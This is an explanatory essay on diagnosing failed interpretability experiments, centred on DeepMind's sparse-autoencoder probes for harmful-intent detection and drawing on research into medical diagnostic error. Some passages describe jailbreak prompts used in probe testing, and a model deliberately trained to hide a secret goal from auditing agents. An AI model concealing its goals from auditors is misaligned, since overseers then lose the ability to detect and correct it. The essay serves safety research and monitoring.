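| Innocent tasks | Count the words, ignore this instruction | Repeat in capitals, list synonyms |
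| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The dense probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did nearly as well on the validation data, but they were distinctly worse than the dense probe on the new data.

### Confirming the failure

The autoencoder probes did worse than a baseline, and with enough latents they did so almost only out of distribution. Sampling error in the test set is unlikely to explain the gap. With 3,850 independent examples split evenly between the classes, an AUROC of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.004. The true standard error is probably larger because the set contains altered versions of the same requests, but the losses reported below are around ten times 0.004.

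However, the dense baseline already scored 0.999, which no probe can clearly beat, so the experiment could not have shown that autoencoder probes were better. This doesn't explain why they were worse, but it does mean that the original prediction still needs a test on a task where dense probes make more mistakes.

Probes with similarly high AUROCs can also differ in ways that matter in use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared two ways of finding a direction for harm in 12 small models. The average AUROCs were 0.982 and 0.975, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first method caught 80% of harmful requests and the second 71%. Smith and colleagues compared probes by AUROC, so their results may understate how much worse the autoencoder probes would be as monitors.

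### The candidate causes

If we rank the tests by probability divided by the time each takes, the dense probe comes first, because it trains quickly and gives evidence about several possible causes. The later tests require work on the autoencoder itself.

| Candidate cause | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations lack the information | Dense probe on the same activations | AUROC of 0.999 on new data | Excluded |
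| Wrong labels | The same probe | At most about 0.1% random errors in the new data | Excluded as the main cause |
| Wrong layer or token | The same probe, with two ways of choosing tokens | Both work | Information is present, but autoencoders at other layers remain open |
| Confound in the probe's training data | Inspect the latents that best separate the classes | Question marks and closing brackets | Found and removed, though others may remain |
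| Programming error | Autoencoder probes on validation data | Nearly perfect scores | Unlikely |
| Autoencoder trained on the wrong text | Retrain it on chat data | Closes about half the gap | Contributes |
| Too few latents | Use 2 to 50, chosen in two ways | Fits the training data but still transfers worse | Not a sufficient explanation |
| Objective discards information | Dense probe on reconstructions | Loses 0.048, or 0.039 after retraining | Probably contributes |
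| Size of the model | None | | Open |

The limit on label errors follows from the dense probe's score and the formula for randomly flipped test labels. This test could miss systematic errors that appear in both the training and test labels.

The conclusion about localization is weaker than the one about missing information. Smith and colleagues found probing most reliable at layer 20, and taking the maximum over all tokens worked about as well as reading the marker that ends the user's turn. But they don't report how autoencoder probes compare across layers, and an autoencoder at another layer might have a cleaner latent for harm.

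### The question-mark confound

In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers looked at the data and found that Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes.

Cleaning the data complicates the comparison, because without the autoencoder the dense probe might have learned the confound and transferred less well. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar confounds with an ordinary probe, and Smith and colleagues think that method would probably have worked here too. Training both kinds of probe on the uncleaned data would show how much the cleaning helped each one.

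The dense probe may still rely on some cue other than harm. Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on other harmful datasets caught at most 30.5% of HarmBench requests, and that performance did not consistently improve with model size between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Their training data included no jailbreaks or innocent tasks, which may be why DeepMind's probes did so much better.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this more directly. The training prompts used the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests. On held-out prompts of this kind, probes on four models (7 to 32 billion parameters) scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher in AUROC than a text-only classifier. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

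Smith and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline. If one also scored close to 0.999 on their new data, the autoencoder probes might have fallen short partly because they didn't learn cues in the wording. A better test would score both kinds of probe on pairs of prompts that have matching words but different intent.

### What retraining and reconstruction show

DeepMind had trained its original autoencoders for the chat model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. The researchers suspected that the autoencoders had missed features specific to chat, so they trained some from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others on it. Both approaches closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

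Two variations meant to help further made no clear difference. One reset some latents to random values before fine-tuning, in case all the latents were already in use. The other added the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data. The second result is weak evidence against the idea that the autoencoder had simply seen too few harmful requests, but Smith and colleagues warn that their setup may be too noisy to reveal small improvements.

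They then trained dense probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. This removes the limit on the number of latents and splits the shortfall in two. Writing $A$ for the AUROC on new data and $k$ for the number of latents,

$$A_{\text{dense}} - A_k = (A_{\text{dense}} - A_{\text{recon}}) + (A_{\text{recon}} - A_k)$$

The first difference is the performance lost by using reconstructions, and the second is the performance lost by using only $k$ latents. With the original autoencoder, the first difference was 0.002 on the validation data and 0.048 on the new data. A probe on reconstructions therefore put about 5% of pairs of new prompts in the wrong order, compared with about 0.1% for a probe on the activations themselves.

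Fine-tuning on chat data reduced the loss by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039, and even that change could be noise. But the fine-tuning closed about half the overall gap, so it may have helped mainly by gathering the information into fewer latents.

Smith and colleagues take the loss as a sign that autoencoders discard relevant information. This is the most likely explanation, but the information may instead survive in the reconstructions, while a probe trained on them learns a direction that works only for the training data. To check, a researcher could train another probe on reconstructions of some of the new data and test it on reconstructions of the rest. A score near 0.999 would mean that the information had survived.

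The researchers also didn't test the objective by changing the loss. The same report describes a modified loss that discourages latents from being active too often, but the team didn't try it on probing. They didn't vary the language model or the property that the probes had to detect, either. Later studies have found that dense probes can detect harmful intent in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, but we can't infer from this how autoencoder probes would do at those sizes.

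### Four remaining explanations

The researchers had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small group of latents. They offer four reasons why a sparse probe might still fail.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Complex concept | Harmful intent depends on many concepts, so even a perfect autoencoder would need many latents | A different method |
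| Blurred latents | A few concepts are enough, but the latents don't match them cleanly | Better autoencoder training |
| Missing latents | The dictionary lacks some of the necessary directions | Better autoencoder training |
| Spurious latents | Accidental patterns also have clean latents, and the probe selects some of them | Removing those latents |

Smith and colleagues guess that several of these contributed to the failure, but the published results don't distinguish between them. Three more tests would do so for all six pairs.

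| Test | Result | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| Select and fit the same number of latents on part of the new data | A high score on the rest points to spurious latents, a low score to one of the others | Spurious from complex, blurred and missing |
| Train one dense probe for each of a few component concepts, then combine their outputs | Good transfer points to blurred or missing latents, poor transfer to a complex concept | Complex from blurred and missing |
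| Using part of the new data, train a probe on all the latents, then add the reconstruction error as an input | A high score from latents alone points to blurred latents, a high score only with the error to missing ones | Blurred from missing |

The first test takes the least effort, so it should come first. The refitted probe may learn a confound in the new data, however, so the researcher should check the probe on a third source. The second test can fail because the researcher chose the wrong component concepts, so a good result is more informative than a poor one.

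The reconstruction result gives some support to missing latents, because the probe had access to every latent through the reconstruction and still did worse. The evidence on complexity is less clear. In four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer found that the direction for harm computed from the maximum over tokens was about 73° from the one computed at the last token. Each direction still worked well on the other kind of activation, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99. This suggests that a dense probe may not be finding one basic concept of harm. But taking the maximum of each coordinate separately changes the activations, so some of the difference may come from the measurement.

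### Was the task a fair test?

In the comments on the report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that sparse probing doesn't test whether autoencoders represent concepts cleanly or completely. He argued that even with a perfect autoencoder, a probe on a few latents might not transfer better than a dense probe. He thought the experiment instead tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he found the arguments for that claim somewhat weak. He would accept a test in which a person chooses which latents the probe may use, based on an understanding of those latents.

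This is a good objection to the original prediction. Smith and colleagues partly concede it, saying they are no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat dense probes on new data. But the objection doesn't apply to the reconstruction result. If nothing were missing, the reconstruction would equal the activation, and a probe would do equally well on either. Marks agrees that poor reconstruction is evidence about autoencoders specifically.

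Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, replied that the probing result was only one of several reasons the team changed its view, and that team members disagreed about how much weight to give it. He argued that if autoencoders are justified by their practical usefulness, they should help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts.

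Another commenter argued that the autoencoder was at a disadvantage because the researchers chose a human concept and then looked for it in the model. The model might use a slightly different concept of harm, and an autoencoder that found the model's concept would score worse on human labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran an experiment close to this suggestion. They selected a few latents that affected refusal, seven in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B, and trained a probe on them to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones. They tested it on held-out plain requests and on jailbreaks that the model had obeyed. They labelled these jailbreaks "harmless" because the model hadn't refused them.

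| Model | Probe | Correct on plain requests | Correct on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Dense | 85% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Selected latents | 88% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 97% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Selected latents | 83% | 66% |

This looks like the advantage the DeepMind team had hoped for, but the target was different. By DeepMind's labels, the dense probe on Llama would have been correct on 97% of the jailbreaks, since they were still harmful. The comparison also favored the sparse probe, because Yeo and colleagues had chosen its latents for their effect on refusal, while the dense probe had only examples in which harm and refusal usually went together. Training a dense probe on whether the model refused would make the comparison fairer. Still, the result suggests that carefully selected latents can separate two properties that the training labels conflate, which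 is close to the use Marks had in mind.

### Was the decision justified?

Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritise research on understanding and improving autoencoders, at least for a while, but to keep using them as a tool. They called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change. They also cited other groups' failures in probing, unlearning and steering, known defects in autoencoders, and the small number of applications in which they beat a good baseline.

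This evidence seems sufficient for deciding how to spend the team's time. The team had tried the obvious fixes, a method that needed much less compute still did better, and the team could return to autoencoders if someone improved them. Declaring autoencoders unsound would require more evidence, because the probing study covered one property in one model and left four explanations open. The researchers don't make that claim, and they describe their view that the field has invested too much in autoencoders as speculation.

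The supporting evidence is also not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-authored the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and both studies relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B, so a weakness specific to that model's autoencoders could have affected both. This is less of a concern because the core experiments were repeated on Llama and other groups reported failures too.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team looked back on the decision in late 2025 and concluded that the prediction about transfer "by and large seems to have been false". The essay cites one partial counterexample, a study in which autoencoders made better classifiers for personal information, though they did worse when all the data were in English. The team also regrets spending so long improving reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, which taught it little about what autoencoders were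 good for. By then the change went beyond autoencoders. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards work that researchers can check on practical tasks.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting or changing known ones. The DeepMind case fits this description. The autoencoder did poorly at detecting harmful intent, which the researchers had specified in advance, but it revealed a question-mark confound they hadn't been looking for. But Peng and colleagues drew the distinction by sorting existing results, so it needs testing on new ones. Those tests should include simple methods as baselines for discovery too.

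## Avoid settling too early, know when to stop, and report the result

The DeepMind team stopped with four explanations still open and reported all of them. Researchers often do worse, either by accepting the first plausible cause or by continuing to make excuses for a method they like. Medical researchers have data on how often the first of these mistakes happens and what reduces it.

### How often doctors miss the right diagnosis

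The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) defines a diagnostic error as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. An incomplete diagnosis counts as inaccurate. By the same standard, a research group that finds out why its experiment failed but never publishes the reason has made an error.

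*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the records of 347 randomly selected patients at five Swiss hospitals. The reviewers found diagnostic errors in 52 cases, or 15% (95% interval 12% to 19%). In 77% of those cases the doctors had considered the right diagnosis late or not at all. In 60% they had delayed or failed to order a necessary test, and in 50% they had given too much weight to another diagnosis.

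Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, studied 100 known errors. Faults in the doctors' thinking contributed to 74% of them, and faults in the system, such as poor communication, to 65%. The most common single cause was premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early, but it was rarely the only cause. The cases with identifiable faults had 5.9 contributing factors on average.

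Both studies judged the doctors afterwards, which is difficult to do reliably. The two reviewers in the Swiss study agreed on 86% of patients, but mostly that there was no error, and they independently agreed on an error in only 18 patients. Attributing an error to a particular bias is even harder. Zwaan and colleagues gave experts on diagnostic error written cases with two equally probable diagnoses and asked which biases the doctor had shown. The experts hardly agreed, and they found twice as many biases when the doctor turned out to be wrong, although the reasoning was the same.

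### Bias or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about whether these errors come mainly from biased thinking or from gaps in knowledge. According to *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (2020), the 2005 study attributed only about 3% of the errors it examined to missing knowledge. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) also blames thinking more than knowledge. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman et al., 2024) argues instead that doctors err because they lack access to the right knowledge.

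In several experiments, telling doctors to be thorough instead of quick made no difference to their accuracy, which suggests that hasty intuition isn't the main problem. In another study, correct diagnoses took less time than wrong ones, but this is weaker evidence because difficult cases take longer and also produce more errors.

The 3% figure depends on the kind of retrospective judgement that Zwaan's experiment calls into question. The experiment shows that experts can't reliably identify biases afterwards, but it doesn't show that biases are rare. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) concludes that biases and knowledge gaps contribute about equally.

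The two causes are also hard to separate. A doctor who settles on the wrong disease may have stopped too soon, or may not have known enough to think of the right one. A researcher who has never heard that later layers can undo steering won't suspect it, however careful they are. Interpretability researchers therefore need a good list of possible causes of failure as well as good habits.

### Which remedies work

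Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 26 studies of tools such as checklists and guided reflection. The tools improved diagnostic accuracy by an average of 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.29), which would move an average doctor to about the 58th percentile. Staal and colleagues found no significant differences between types of tool, so the case for preferring one type depends on smaller studies.

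General reminders have the weakest support. *Diagnostic Reboot* describes a trial of the mnemonic "SLOW", which prompted doctors to slow down and think about a case but made no difference to their accuracy.

Training about biases has mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) describes a randomised trial in which trained mental health professionals made fewer errors, and another study in which training didn't help medical students. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) cites another study in which trained students did better. Both successful studies used test cases designed to provoke particular biases. That probably favours people who have just learned about those biases, so training may help less with real cases.

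Checklists seem to work better when they concern the patient's complaint. In one study, a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case significantly improved accuracy, but a checklist of questions about biased thinking didn't. However, Kämmer and colleagues found that checklists didn't improve students' accuracy when they left out the right diagnosis.

Another approach is deliberate reflection, described in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*. The doctor gives an initial diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it, and the expected findings that are absent. The doctor then does the same for each alternative diagnosis. Two reviews rank this among the most effective remedies, but *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018) found no benefit. Reflection may help only people who know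 enough to interpret the findings. In one experiment, it helped students with simple cases and more experienced doctors with complex ones.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (2016) reports odds ratios of 2.31 for first-year residents and 2.03 for second-year residents, which would be large effects. But these figures may be average scores instead, because their confidence intervals (1.89 to 2.73 and 1.49 to 2.57) are symmetric around the estimates. Intervals for odds ratios normally extend further above the estimate than below it.

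A second examiner may help more than a second look by the same person. In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, residents could return to any case they had diagnosed. Half of their diagnoses were wrong, and they changed only 8% of the wrong ones. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2019) describes an emergency department where a radiologist reread every X-ray within 12 hours and the staff discussed common mistakes each month. Error rates fell significantly, but the study wasn't randomised, so other changes may have contributed.

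Most of the other evidence comes from written cases. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) notes that researchers have studied clinicians' thinking mainly in experiments and simulations. Nobody has shown that these remedies work in interpretability research, but the ones that suit it take little effort.

### A second person, written predictions and a log

The second examiner in a research group can be a colleague who argues for another cause. The colleague should see the data and the one-sentence statement of the failure before hearing the favoured explanation. They then name the cause they find most likely and propose the test that takes the least work to distinguish it from the favoured explanation. This goes a little beyond the medical evidence, because the radiologist gave an independent opinion and wasn't asked to disagree.

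Before each test, the researcher writes down what each remaining cause predicts. Aamir and Bin Adil did this publicly when they fixed their pass mark for the capitulation direction in advance, but a dated file is enough for everyday work. For the imaginary sarcasm probe, which scored an AUROC of 0.56, an entry might read:

> The test is to correct the labels and retrain on the same reviews. If wrong labels caused the failure, the AUROC should rise above 0.65. If the layer, the model's size or the objective caused it, the AUROC should stay below 0.60. Anything in between is inconclusive.

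Writing this also shows whether the test is useful. If the result would be the same whatever the cause, the researcher can skip the test. The entry should include findings that are expected but missing, as in deliberate reflection. For example, if wrong labels caused the failure, some of the probe's confident mistakes should look correct to a human reader.

The log contains these predictions, the results, and every explanation the group has tried, including those it dropped. *A Proposed Systematic Approach to the Cognitive Autopsy for Internists* (Berlin and Fletcher, 2022) proposes a similar process for doctors after an error. The doctor assembles a timeline, then looks for external factors, such as equipment and communication, and for failures to obtain, interpret or combine information. If several people were involved, a moderator interviews them separately. So far, the only evidence for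 the method is that doctors who tried it found it useful.

A log kept during the diagnosis is more reliable than a timeline written afterwards, which relies on memory. Someone who already knows the answer may remember having suspected it all along.

### Agents that fixate on an early hypothesis

AI agents also settle too early. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that investigates models using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. Anthropic tested it on a model trained to have a goal and keep it secret. The agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and one of its main weaknesses was fixating on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings for further investigation, the success rate rose to 42%.

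That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that pooling cured the fixation. If attempts were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeded would be

$$1 - 0.87^4 = 0.43$$

The gain could therefore come from extra attempts, if something could pick out the right answer. A useful control would be to run the same number of agents without letting them share findings, then have another agent choose among their answers. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same task it used to test them, which may have inflated both figures.

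Running several copies of one agent doesn't guarantee different ideas. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on agents that proposed ways to fix faults in models. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique. A group using agents for diagnosis could assign each one a different cause to argue for, and let them compare evidence only after each has tested its assigned cause.

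### Excuses that save the method

The opposite mistake is to keep making excuses for the method when it fails. A researcher might blame a failed probe on noisy labels, then on the layer when clean labels don't help, then on the size of the model. Any of these explanations could be right, and much of diagnosis is checking them. The mistake is to accept each one without testing it and trust the method as much as before.

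Each excuse has a cost in probability. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that a method is sound. A sound method would fail a given experiment 30% of the time, because of bad data or some other outside fault, and an unsound one would fail 95% of the time. After three independent failures, the odds that the method is sound are

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \left(\frac{0.30}{0.95}\right)^3 = 0.126$$

or a probability of 0.11. These numbers are invented, but they show how three individually plausible excuses can add up to an implausible story. If one fault, such as a shared dataset, could explain all three failures, they aren't independent and count for less.

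The philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists may repair a theory after a failed prediction, but they wanted the repair to predict something new. The proposal of Neptune predicted the planet's position, and astronomers found it within about a degree of that position. The proposal of Vulcan also made a prediction, whose failure eventually counted against the proposal.

An excuse for an interpretability method's failure should meet the same standard, as the four that Kantamneni and colleagues tested for sparse autoencoders did. If the layer was wrong, the method should work at another layer, on examples the researcher hasn't used yet. If such a success is 16 times as probable for a sound method as for an unsound one, it raises the probability that the method in the example is sound from 0.11 to 0.67. If the method fails again, the researcher should lower their confidence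 in it before proposing another excuse.

It also helps to check the excuse against earlier successes. If the excuse is that small models can't represent sarcasm well enough for a probe, then a published sarcasm probe that worked on a model of the same size needs an explanation. If the excuse turns out to be right, it describes a limit of the method. A method that works only on large models with carefully checked labels may still be useful, but its users should report those limits.

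### When to stop

It is best to choose the stopping rules and the time budget before the first test, because a researcher who is one test away from saving a favourite method will usually want to run it. Four rules cover most cases:

- Stop with a diagnosis when one cause has a probability of about 0.9, repairing it brings the result up to the expected level on new data, and undoing the repair brings the failure back.
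- Stop without a diagnosis when no remaining test could change what the group does next, or when every such test costs more than the answer is worth.
- Stop when the budget runs out, and report the remaining causes as open.
- Stop testing and return to the list when "other" becomes one of the most probable causes.

The sarcasm example shows how the last two rules work. Suppose the control for programming errors misses one bug in ten and never raises a false alarm, the layer sweep has the error rates assumed earlier, and the other tests are right 90% of the time. The researcher has ten hours and spends nine on the control, the sweep and the relabelling, none of which finds a fault.

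| Cause | Before testing | After three tests (9 hours) | If all five tests find nothing (33 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Localization | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Scale | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Objective | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Implementation | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

After nine hours, scale is the leading candidate but is still less likely than not. The next test takes four hours, so the researcher stops and reports an unresolved failure. With a larger budget, the researcher could run the remaining two tests. If they also found nothing, "other" would rise to 0.28, which would justify looking for new causes. Localization would be at 0.29 because the sweep was the test most likely to miss a real fault, so sweeping other tokens would also make sense.

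### A template for the write-up

A negative result is most useful when readers can see which explanations it excludes. The template below has six parts and uses the sarcasm probe as an example. The baseline and individual scores are invented too.

| Part | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The one-sentence statement and the checks it survived | A linear probe for sarcasm at layer 6, last token, scored 0.56. A word-counting classifier scored 0.70. Noise and low power don't explain the gap. |
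| Causes tested | Each cause, its test and the prediction written beforehand | Implementation: plant a signal. Localization: probe all 12 layers. Data: correct the labels and retrain. |
| Results | Every result, including inconclusive ones | The probe found the planted signal. No layer beat the shuffled-label threshold. Corrected labels raised the score to 0.57. |
| Causes left open | Causes with no test, and gaps in the tests | Scale and objective are untested. The sweep covered only the last token. |
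| Confidence | A probability for each cause, including "other" | Scale 0.45, objective 0.22, localization 0.12, other 0.11, data 0.07, implementation 0.02. |
| What would change the verdict | A specific result that would raise or lower the leading cause | A score above 0.70 on a larger model of the same family would support scale. A score still near 0.56 would count against it. |

In the summary of such a report, the group can write that the probe failed, that programming errors and wrong labels are unlikely explanations, and that they didn't test whether the model was too small to represent sarcasm. They shouldn't conclude that it was too small.

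*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the details matter to other researchers. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory accounts of how a network performs the same task. A third found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. The paper proposes a public platform where researchers could share negative results, replications and partial results that don't fit into papers, and comment on or revise them at any time.

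They also want auditors to check whether the researchers stated a hypothesis before or after seeing the data. In the template, this means marking any cause the group added after the tests began. An explanation that someone thought of after seeing the results may be right, but those results can't also be used to test it.

They also propose recording what each claim depends on, down to individual experiments and plots. If an assumption later turns out to be false, readers can find every conclusion that relied on it. For the sarcasm probe, the report would state that the layer sweep and the relabelling test used the same code to extract activations. A bug in that code would cast doubt on the conclusions about both localization and data.

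Lan and colleagues haven't yet tested the platform, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. This template carries the same risk, because a group can fill in all six parts after considering only the causes it already believed in. The report should therefore also name the colleague who argued for another cause and state that cause.
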